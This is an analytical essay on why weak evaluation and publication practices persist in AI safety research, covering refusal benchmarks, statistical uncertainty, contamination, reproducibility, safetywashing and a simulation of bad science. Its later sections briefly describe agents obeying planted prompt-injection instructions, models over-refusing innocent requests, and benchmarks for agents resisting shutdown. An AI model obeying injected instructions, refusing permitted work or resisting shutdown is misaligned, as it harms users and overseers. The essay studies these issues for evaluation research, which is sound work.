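# Why weak evaluation and publication practices persist in AI research

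## What weak evaluation means and how AI results are published

Researchers and companies judge AI models mostly by testing them. The most common test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. The results often go onto a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can or would cause harm, or whether its safeguards hold. AI researchers have complained for more than a decade about how their field tests models and publishes results, and many of the practices they complain about are still common.

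Weak evaluation is testing whose results cannot support the claims people base on them. The same test can therefore be good enough for one claim but not for another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) expresses this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. For example, a score of 98% on a list of harmful requests is a measurement, and "this model refuses harmful requests" is an inference from it. Most of the problems come from the assumptions, which people seldom write down.

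### How a score became proof

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, paid for much of early AI and was promised a lot in return. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work it supported, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. By the late 1980s, after disappointments and budget cuts, the agency wanted a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it adopted the Common Task Framework. Under this framework, researchers all work on the same concrete problem with the same public training data, and their systems are then tested on data the researchers have not seen.

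Bernard Koch and David Peterson have traced how benchmarks of this kind spread from funding decisions to the whole field. A new method now gains acceptance largely by beating the "state of the art", the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

There is a serious case that benchmarks worked despite their flaws. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every standard criticism of them but cites the example of ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark at the centre of the 2010s AI boom. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet also ranked higher on many other datasets, although their accuracy figures did not carry over. The ranking held even on a dataset that researchers had built to resemble ImageNet only in size.

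That defence is less helpful for safety testing. Somebody deciding whether to release a chatbot wants to know how often it will help a user who asks for a weapon. This is an absolute number, the kind that failed to carry over, and they can't work it out from knowing that the new model does better than last year's. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found that the aims also differ, since benchmarking typically reports an average while safety evaluations often look for the worst case.

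### One claim, from test to reader

To test whether a model refuses harmful requests, somebody has to write the requests, run the model on them and decide what counts as a good reply. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the reply did not facilitate the harm. Developers report their tests of a model in a system card, usually on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a rate of 96.34% for the bare model that software developers use and 98.54% on the consumer site, where extra instructions steer the model. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a rate of 98.76%, against 97.27% for the previous model, and Anthropic concluded from this that the new model "more reliably refuses" such requests.

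A score might measure refusal, safety or something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers name. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from psychology, where testers have long had to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly.

The simplest way to measure refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that combine several media, a reply counts as a refusal if its first 20 characters contain a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". The researchers inspected outputs by hand and judged that their list caught every refusal, but a reply that apologises and then helps would also count as a refusal. Phrase lists also vary between papers, according to *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), so two published refusal rates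 may rest on different definitions of refusal.

Even when scoring is careful, refusal may be the wrong thing to count. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The user may be planning a holiday display or a bomb. Researchers call such questions dual-use. OpenAI now trains its models to be as helpful as safety allows on these questions, instead of simply choosing between answering and refusing.

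In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in biology. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, identical except that the target protein came from a harmless, borderline or dangerous source, and ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing dangerous targets from harmless ones but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. On the dangerous targets, nine of 18 leading models sometimes hedged and then helped, which a yes-or-no score doesn't capture. The researchers all work for one company, and AI models did the grading. People may also reasonably disagree about which of these prompts a model should refuse, though the mismatch between refusing a lot and refusing the right things doesn't depend much on that.

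*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar result. Across 21 models, the rate of refusing innocent requests had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the innocent requests but still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. With only 21 models, however, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the data are consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction.

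Results can also depend on the length of the conversation tested. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 5 gave a harmless reply 99.28% of the time. When Anthropic had another model play a user over several turns, Claude Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 69% of conversations, give or take 9 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single bad turn makes the whole conversation count as a failure, and the extra instructions on the consumer site raised the second figure to 90%. Still, a reader who saw only the 99.28% would learn little about how the model behaves in long conversations.

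Even if a test measures the right property, its score may not hold for new cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let the score serve as an estimate for them: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are drawn independently and at random from one population, and there are enough cases. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. Refusal tests have trouble meeting the second condition because nobody has a list of all harmful requests to draw from, so test makers invent requests or reuse old ones. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data are easily available, and another 27.0% relied on it in part.

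The size of a benchmark matters more than people tend to expect. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses JailbreakBench, a public refusal benchmark with 100 harmful prompts, as a test case. If a model refuses 98 of the 100, a standard 95% interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 93% to 99.5%, so a rival that refuses 95 may be just as good. Even a model that refuses all 100 could have a true failure rate of about 3%. These figures also treat one try per prompt as conclusive, although a model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

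An error estimate would alert readers to all this, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anthropic does include error margins in its card. They are useful, but they don't settle how to describe a difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% where its predecessor had scored 97.46%, a gap well outside the margins. Anthropic calls the new rate "slightly below" that of recent models and overall performance on these tests broadly comparable. That description is accurate, but so is saying that the new model fails about 44% more often than its predecessor. The Claude 4.1 card used the phrase "more reliably" for an improvement of similar size.

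The independence condition fails when a model was trained on the test questions. This is called contamination, and publishing benchmarks openly makes it more likely, because developers train on text they collect from the internet. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute, Hardt compares the result to a worse student who has crammed better for the exam. A milder version of the problem can occur even if the questions haven't leaked. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer who trains hard against the known style of a test can raise the score without making the model much safer elsewhere. OpenAI took a precaution against this for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around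 a model's refusals) came from an automated attacker whose output the company had kept out of training.

Selective reporting is running several tests or versions and publishing only the favourable results. Readers cannot see the tests that a company ran and left out. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Google of a related practice. He says its safety report compares the new model sometimes with one older model and sometimes with another, so that the new one always looks better. Companies do publish some unfavourable results. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did.

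*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy among the uses of benchmark results. Rankings also inform decisions. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis launched a safety leaderboard to help users and decision-makers choose between models, based on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

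Caveats tend to get lost when results are summarized. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* of Astra calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" with no figure beside the phrase. The full card explains that OpenAI built its main refusal tests from cases its earlier models had handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It adds that the company ran the tests without the product's outer safeguards, and that readers should generally not compare the scores with those in older cards. A reader who took the error rates for those of the finished product would be too pessimistic, so weak evaluation can also make a model look less safe than it is.

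### Where results appear and who checks them

Academic AI research appears mainly at conferences. The largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each have one fixed submission deadline a year, after which volunteer reviewers have a few weeks to read the papers. Reviewers judge the written argument and rarely rerun the experiments. The volume of papers is large. The review by Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles, drawn from these three conferences since 2018 and three language-processing conferences since 2020.

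Most authors post their paper as a preprint, before it has passed peer review, usually on the server arXiv. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not vouch for the results. Many preprints are later reviewed by a conference and some never are, but other researchers cite them from the day they are posted.

Companies publish results in announcements and system cards, which no outside reviewer has to approve. Anthropic states that it ran most of its Claude Opus 5 evaluations in-house. It also paid for some testing by outside evaluators. One outside firm spent roughly 100 hours testing safeguards against cyberattacks, and another spent around 16. Errors are corrected after publication, if someone notices them. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests,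 on 22 September because it had configured the tests wrongly. OpenAI deserves credit for logging the change publicly, but anyone who consulted the card during the nineteen days before the correction saw the wrong scores.

Forum posts are the least formal channel, and a good deal of AI safety work appears there, especially on the discussion site LessWrong. Readers vote and comment, but nobody has to check the claims. Even so, forum users do some of the checking that the other channels lack. In the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, the reviewer went through Anthropic's card section by section and called its refusal test saturated at 99.78%, meaning that scores were too close to the ceiling to separate good models from better ones. The later Opus 5 scored 96.34%, but this is very weak evidence that the models got worse, because Anthropic updates its tests between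 cards.

### Four explanations of why weak evaluation persists

None of these faults is obscure, so why do they last? There are four candidate explanations, and they predict different things.

One possible explanation is that researchers don't know their methods are weak. If so, a weak practice should fade within a few years of a well-known critique, and researchers with better statistical training should make fewer of these errors.

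Weak evaluation may persist because better methods do not exist. Weidinger and colleagues note that generative AI is designed for open-ended use, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure. The same input can also produce different outputs, and some harms may develop only over long relationships with users. Testing can be expensive too. Running HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours on specialised chips, whereas older benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. If this explanation is right, weak practice should be most common where measurement is difficult or expensive, and researchers should switch soon after a better, affordable method appears. The explanation does not fit missing error bars well, because the statistics behind them are about a century old and cost almost nothing to use.

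In the remaining two explanations, people know better and could do better. Under individual rewards, weak work persists because it takes less time, yields more papers or a better launch, and has few bad consequences for its author. Under lock-in, a practice persists because anyone who abandons it alone is worse off, even if everyone would gain by abandoning it together. For example, if a researcher replaces the standard benchmark with a sounder one, reviewers may have nothing to compare the result with.

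Rewards and lock-in look alike from outside, since both keep people using methods they distrust, but they have different effects once everybody else reforms. If rewards are the cause, weak work still benefits the person who keeps doing it, perhaps more than before, so a reform lasts only as long as somebody enforces it. If lock-in is the cause, each person now prefers the new practice because the others have adopted it, and one coordinated switch should last without enforcement. Game theorists would call the first a prisoner's dilemma and the second a coordination game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described both in general terms in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that some failures last because the people able to fix them would gain little or lose by doing so, and others because a system has broken in several places at once, so that it can be improved only if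 everyone acts together.

Different practices may well have different causes, and a single practice may have several. Ignorance already looks like an unlikely cause at the large companies. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 warning that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may poorly predict how a model behaves in actual use. Four months earlier, the company had put a single-prompt test first in the harmful-request results of its Opus 5 card, followed by the less flattering multi-turn results.

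## How good safety benchmarks are and whether they have improved

Choosing between the four explanations requires knowing how much safety testing is weak and whether it has improved. Researchers have studied the first question extensively since 2024, but the second much less. Most of them examined a set of benchmarks only once, so their results can't show a trend.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

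Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* One author categorized every benchmark and a second checked the results. The paper describes the exact counts as indicative trends, which seems right, since many of the categories require judgement.

They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test risks that people already understand, using triggers fixed in advance, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of a risk that people already expect. Five test for problems known from other machine-learning research, such as models doing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two are meant to reveal dangers that nobody had foreseen.

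This imbalance is partly justified. Testing a model on known jailbreaks is the right way to learn whether it resists them, and a fixed list of questions could hardly cover a risk that nobody has thought of. The imbalance becomes a problem when people treat a pass as evidence of safety in general. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) came with a statement of the risks they leave out.

The figures on scoring are more worrying. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly on the proportion of passes and failures, so a rude joke counts as much as a working bomb recipe. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those come with a principled reason for the levels chosen. In 143 benchmarks (68%), each test consists of one message and one reply.

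Nearly all the benchmark makers (94%) acknowledged some uncertainty in their results, usually in a disclaimer. In the review by Bean and colleagues, far fewer accounted for it when comparing results. The two reviews cover different benchmarks and count different things, so the gap between them is inexact, but it suggests that people who build benchmarks do know about uncertainty.

### From a refusal rate to real exposure

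Test makers decide how many prompts to write on each topic, but real users ask about some topics far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

Multiplying two numbers gives a rough idea of how often users would run into a failure on a given topic. The first is the share of harmful test prompts on that topic that the model fails to refuse. The second is the share of real messages about that topic.

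The worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark built around government regulations and company policies, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Two rows of the printed table don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, the table gives a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079. The result should therefore be (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, but the printed result is 0.0115. For sexual content, the formula gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090, but the printed result is 0.0012.

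The fuller results in the appendix explain the mismatch. The two topics have swapped refusal rates and final results, while the prevalences stayed in the right rows. With the appendix's refusal rates the sums work:

| Topic | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Calibrated frequency | About one message in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 91,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 14,600 |
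| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 830 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 87 |

The slip also appears in the main text, which lists violence instead of sexual content as the category with the highest exposure. The general point still holds, because the model's failure rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of about nine, while the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about a thousand.

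The estimates depend on WildChat's users resembling everyone else, and the researchers warn that they may not. The formula also leaves out severity, so it can't be used to judge whether a thousand failures on sexual content matter more than one on self-harm.

A figure weighted in this way is easy to misread. Yu and colleagues built their own small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the researchers' standard equally often, 12.5% of the time. After weighting by severity, by how far the replies fell short and by the number of users, the researchers estimated a burden 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. But they assumed that ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers as Claude (59% against 3%), so by their own formula GPT-5.6 Sol's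 average shortfall per conversation was somewhat smaller. The 14-fold difference could help a regulator decide which product to inspect first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two.

Estimating actual harm from exposure requires still more numbers, some of which don't exist. In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a chatbot service with a thousand daily users. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of queries that are jailbreaks (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591, which gives a cost on the order of $10,000 a year. Nobody knows what fraction of jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the figure for all jailbreaks. The $31,591 is also an average on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the ordinary average needed to calculate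 an expected cost. If the awards follow a log-normal curve, the ordinary average would be about 13 times as high.

The researchers offer this only as an illustration of the method. It suggests that some of the problems they criticise have no ready fix, which fits the explanation that better methods don't yet exist. But a lack of better methods doesn't excuse failing to list the risks a test doesn't cover.

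### Trying to run the code

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, checked whether other people can run the tests. They looked for every benchmark paper on jailbreaks, hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) or prompt injection (instructions to a model hidden in material it reads, such as a web page) published between the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024. They found 31 papers, 27 of them with a public repository. Two doctoral researchers independently tried for up to four hours to get each repository working, and the study counted the better result.

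Twelve of the 31 papers (39%) had code that ran without changes. The reported percentages work out at 21 papers whose code eventually ran, three whose code didn't, and seven that offered only data or nothing. So the code worked as supplied for half of the 24 papers that had any. The study's claim that 61% of repositories need modifications is too harsh, since it counts the seven papers with no code to modify.

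The usual problems were mundane, such as mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that existed only on the author's computer, but they can still affect results. For example, OpenAI changed the commands in its software library, which broke older programs and caused problems in six of the 27 repositories. One of Chu and colleagues' testers rewrote the commands, and the other patched the library. Both got the code running, but later readers would not know about their changes. If two laboratories did the same, they could report results on the same benchmark after running different programs. The study doesn't show whether the scores would differ, or by how much.

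Chu and colleagues found that 87% of the benchmark papers had accessible repositories, compared with 44% of 382 other papers on the same three topics. But only 6% of the benchmarks came with ethical guidance in the repository, although many contain harmful material. For example, JailbreakBench, the 100-prompt refusal benchmark, has a companion repository with 940 successful jailbreak responses and no notice about responsible use.

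Chu and colleagues also studied how quickly benchmark papers gain citations, dividing each paper's citations by the number of days since its release. This citation rate correlated strongly (0.71) with the h-index of the paper's most prominent author, a measure that combines how much a researcher has published with how often others cite it. Papers with working code also gained citations faster than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004), but code that needed repairs brought no significant advantage. Tidy code, as measured by automated checks of style and complexity, brought no significant advantage either. Prominent authors didn't write tidier code than others.

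The researchers conclude that the field rewards code that works, regardless of how well it is written. The evidence that working code is rewarded is weaker than it seems. The significant comparison was with papers that had no accessible code, and only three papers had code that failed, too few to show much about whether broken code reduces citations. Prominent authors may attract citations through their reputation or by making more useful benchmarks, and the researchers say they can't separate the two. The finding that quality goes unrewarded is also based on a style checker, which can't assess whether a test measures safety, so it may not apply to sound measurement.

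### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety benchmark can run without errors and still measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for one version of this problem, in which safety scores rise simply because models are becoming more capable. The term means presenting these capability gains as progress in safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark would count for more because of its units.

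Next they reduced each model's 12 scores to one number. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If the weights are w₁ to w₁₂, the capability score of model i is

capability score = Bᵢ₁w₁ + Bᵢ₂w₂ + … + Bᵢ₁₂w₁₂

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, which means a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the rest.

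Finally, Ren and colleagues scored the same models on safety benchmarks, flipping the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety and capability scores. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They mostly got similar results when they replaced the capability score with the computing power used in training.

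| Safety area | Benchmarks | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Ethical behaviour | MACHIAVELLI, Sycophancy | −0.50, −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions), CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −0.37, 0.29, 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Supervising AI that knows more than its supervisor | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
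| Older attacks on text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks | Three methods | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP (biology, chemistry, cybersecurity) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. They treat a correlation with the capability score below 0.40 as low, and note that capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. That average is a somewhat too low reference point, because a combined score correlates better with its parts than the parts do with each other. If the capability score explains 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at about 0.84, the square root of 0.708. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and QuALITY still look like capability tests by that stricter standard, but Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, looks less like one.

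When the correlation is high, a new model's better score is poor evidence that its developers worked on safety specifically, because a bigger model would probably have scored better anyway. The property can still be important, and the benchmark can still measure it. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in one respect, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues suggest that problems of this kind will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere.

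A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero too. The large negative correlations for weapons knowledge are almost guaranteed by the scoring. WMDP tests knowledge that would help someone make weapons, and Ren and colleagues counted correct answers against the model, so models that know more score lower.

How useful a score is also depends on what people use it for. The Brier score measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models it correlated with accuracy at 0.955, so ranking models by it mostly ranks them by accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 for RMS calibration error, which leaves out the part that rewards accuracy. They point out that the Brier score may still work well for comparing two methods on a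 single model.

These correlations are rough because they are based on 26 models. A measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.7, so it is hard to separate high correlations from low ones. Models from the same family are also hardly independent observations. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues said that researchers should recheck the correlations as training methods change.

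In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Their question was broader, so their results don't replace the earlier figures for each area. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as refusal or bias, and compared how the benchmarks in each group ranked the models. Two good tests of refusal should rank the models similarly.

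Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models very differently. By contrast, capability tests of reasoning and knowledge ranked models so similarly that the researchers doubted whether the tests measure different things. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Desai and colleagues say the weak agreement on safety may mean that some of the tests are bad, or that a word like "bias" covers several things and each test measures one of them. Either way, a good score on one refusal benchmark is weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

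Both studies cast doubt on BBQ, a popular bias test whose questions invite a stereotyped answer. The text doesn't settle the answer in the ambiguous version, but it does in the other, so a model can get that one right by reading carefully. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between scores on the unambiguous version and general capability. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do.

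### Do tests of AI agents contradict each other?

An agent is an AI model that can act, for instance by sending emails or running programs. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models on four agent benchmarks to see whether the models would rank in the same order on each. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks on request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to hit a performance target.

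Li and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how closely four safety rankings of AI models agreed. W is 1 when all the rankings match and close to 0 when high places on some lists are offset by low places on others. They got 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that the four rankings are no more alike than random ones. Grok 4.20, for example, ranked as the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

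Some disagreement between safety benchmarks is expected because they can test different skills. A model could easily refuse a criminal's request but follow an instruction planted in an email, or the reverse. If this were the only reason for the disagreement, the lesson would be that one benchmark is not enough to support claims about an agent's "safety".

There are also reasons to distrust the number itself. On InjecAgent, ten of the 12 models never failed and an eleventh failed once in 50 cases, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes between them. On AgentDojo, virtually every attack worked against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (an attack success rate of 1.00), yet none of the three failed a single case on InjecAgent, which tests the same risk.

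Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo result is genuine. They argue that these very capable agents follow every instruction they find, including the planted ones, and that the rankings were consistent across four of AgentDojo's five settings. However, they calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction inverted every rate, and the rankings would still be just as consistent across settings. Nothing in the paper proves that this happened.

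Recalculating W from the printed scores of the 11 models with complete results, with a correction for ties, gives 0.19, which is still no better than chance. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01) and makes Grok 4.20 the least safe of the 11 on all four benchmarks, so most of the contradiction would disappear. Until someone checks the direction of that column, the study is weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict each other.

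### Has anything improved?

There is much less evidence on whether safety benchmarks have improved than on how good they are now. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 110 studies critical of benchmarking. These show that researchers have kept objecting, but not whether the practices they object to have become rarer.

Chu and colleagues tested for change over time by splitting 30 of their benchmarks into half-year groups. They found no significant difference in code style (p = 0.83), in the share that ran (p = 0.82) or in ethical guidance (p = 0.50). Only installation guides improved (p = 0.007), probably because a couple of early benchmarks lowered the starting point.

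The finding of "no significant improvement" is weak here. The four groups contain 2, 9, 16 and 3 benchmarks, so only a dramatic change would show up. The test also tracked whether the code could run at all, which was true of more than 80% of the benchmarks with code in every period, leaving little room to improve. It did not cover the share that ran without changes, which is the better-known 39% figure. In favour of the pessimistic reading, newer code has had less time to fall out of step with updated libraries, so it should have done better even if it was written no more carefully. But the sample excludes benchmarks released after November 2024.

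Li and colleagues' catalogue of agent benchmarks shows more mixed results. The number of benchmarks rose from two in 2023 to 40 by March 2026, and they came to cover a wider range of risks. Tests of an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, appeared only in 2025 and 2026. Methods still need considerable improvement. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 don't measure whether the agent still does useful work, so an agent that refused every task would look perfectly safe. None focuses mainly on whether an agent behaves consistently when the same request is worded differently.

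The clearest sign that weak practices persist comes from BBQ, a bias benchmark. In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised developers, naming Google DeepMind, for reporting results on the version with clear answers as a safety result. BBQ's makers had included that version only as a contrast to the ambiguous one. Two years later, Desai and colleagues report that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. This is a single benchmark, and the two papers may not mean exactly the same BBQ score. But it shows a practice continuing after a specific criticism, which the large one-off audits cannot show.

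Practice appears to have worsened in at least one area, corruption robustness, which is a model's ability to cope with damaged inputs such as blurred pictures. According to Ren and colleagues, early researchers in this area proposed measures that controlled for general capability, but later researchers drifted towards measures that correlate more closely with it. A lack of better methods can't explain this shift, because the better measures already existed.

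## How career rewards spread poor methods

If researchers drift away from a better measure they already have, the worse one probably benefits them in some way. It may help them publish more papers, which help them get jobs. Some researchers may cut corners on purpose, but the best-known account of how career rewards spread poor methods doesn't depend on their doing so. That account and most of the evidence for it come from outside AI.

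In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), the cognitive scientist Paul Smaldino and the anthropologist Richard McElreath argue that research methods evolve by a process like natural selection. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they have, and offspring resemble their parents. Laboratories differ in their methods, and some methods produce more publications. Students learn methods from their supervisors, and successful students start their own laboratories. Methods that produce more publications should therefore spread, whether or not they produce knowledge.

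Ignorance and career rewards are hard to separate as explanations of weak work. If a statistical misunderstanding makes positive results easier to get, people who hold it will publish more and train more students, so the reward system can keep producing people who don't know better. Smaldino and McElreath point to some evidence from psychology that common misunderstandings have this effect, while misunderstandings that hurt careers are much rarer. If they are right, teaching better statistics will achieve less than its supporters hope.

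### The model

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish what they find. Each laboratory has a power, W, the probability that its methods detect a real effect. It also has an effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes to avoid false positives (findings of effects that don't exist).

Care takes time. In each period a laboratory starts a study with probability

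h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

If the hypothesis is false, the study still gives a positive result with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

More effort lowers this false-positive rate, while more power raises it, because the easiest way to detect every true effect is to report a positive result for every hypothesis.

A fraction b of new hypotheses are true, and laboratories can publish a new finding only if it is positive. Leaving replication aside, a laboratory's expected output per period is therefore

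papers = h × [bW + (1 − b)α]

The simulations use a power of 0.8 and a base rate b of 0.1. At effort 75, the false-positive rate is 0.8 / 16, or 0.05. Out of 1,000 studies, 100 test true hypotheses and produce 80 true positives, while 900 test false hypotheses and produce 45 false positives. Of these 125 publishable results, 64% are true. At effort 1, the false-positive rate is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67, so the same 1,000 studies produce 80 true positives and 600 false ones.

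| Effort | Studies per period | False-positive rate | Papers per period | Share of papers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 0.078 | 64% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 0.199 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 12% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one, mainly because each of its studies is 5.4 times as likely to produce something publishable. It also works faster, running 1.6 times as many studies.

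The careless laboratory even publishes more true findings per period (0.08 against 0.05), although readers can't tell them from the false ones. This is because, in the model, carelessness doesn't reduce a laboratory's statistical power. In reality, a study with too few participants usually also misses more true effects, so the assumption favors careless laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that they made it partly for convenience.

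After each period, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change. All laboratories start at effort 75. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort change, effort fell and false findings multiplied, even though no laboratory in the simulation cheats or chooses its methods.

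The simulation shows the direction of change but gives very little evidence of its speed. One laboratory closes per period, so a laboratory lasts about 100 periods, and a run of a million periods covers about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. The pace depends on arbitrary settings, such as letting only 1% of new laboratories change their effort, typically by about one point. AI's boom is little more than a decade old, which is hardly enough time for poor methods to spread by new laboratories inheriting them from old ones. If career rewards have damaged AI research, they have probably done so mostly through faster processes, such as researchers copying successful colleagues or knowingly doing what gets rewarded. Smaldino and McElreath expect copying to speed up the decline.

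### Why replication doesn't stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories catch false findings by replicating each other's work, under conditions very favourable to replication. Laboratories could publish every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort fell more slowly under these rules but still reached its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications.

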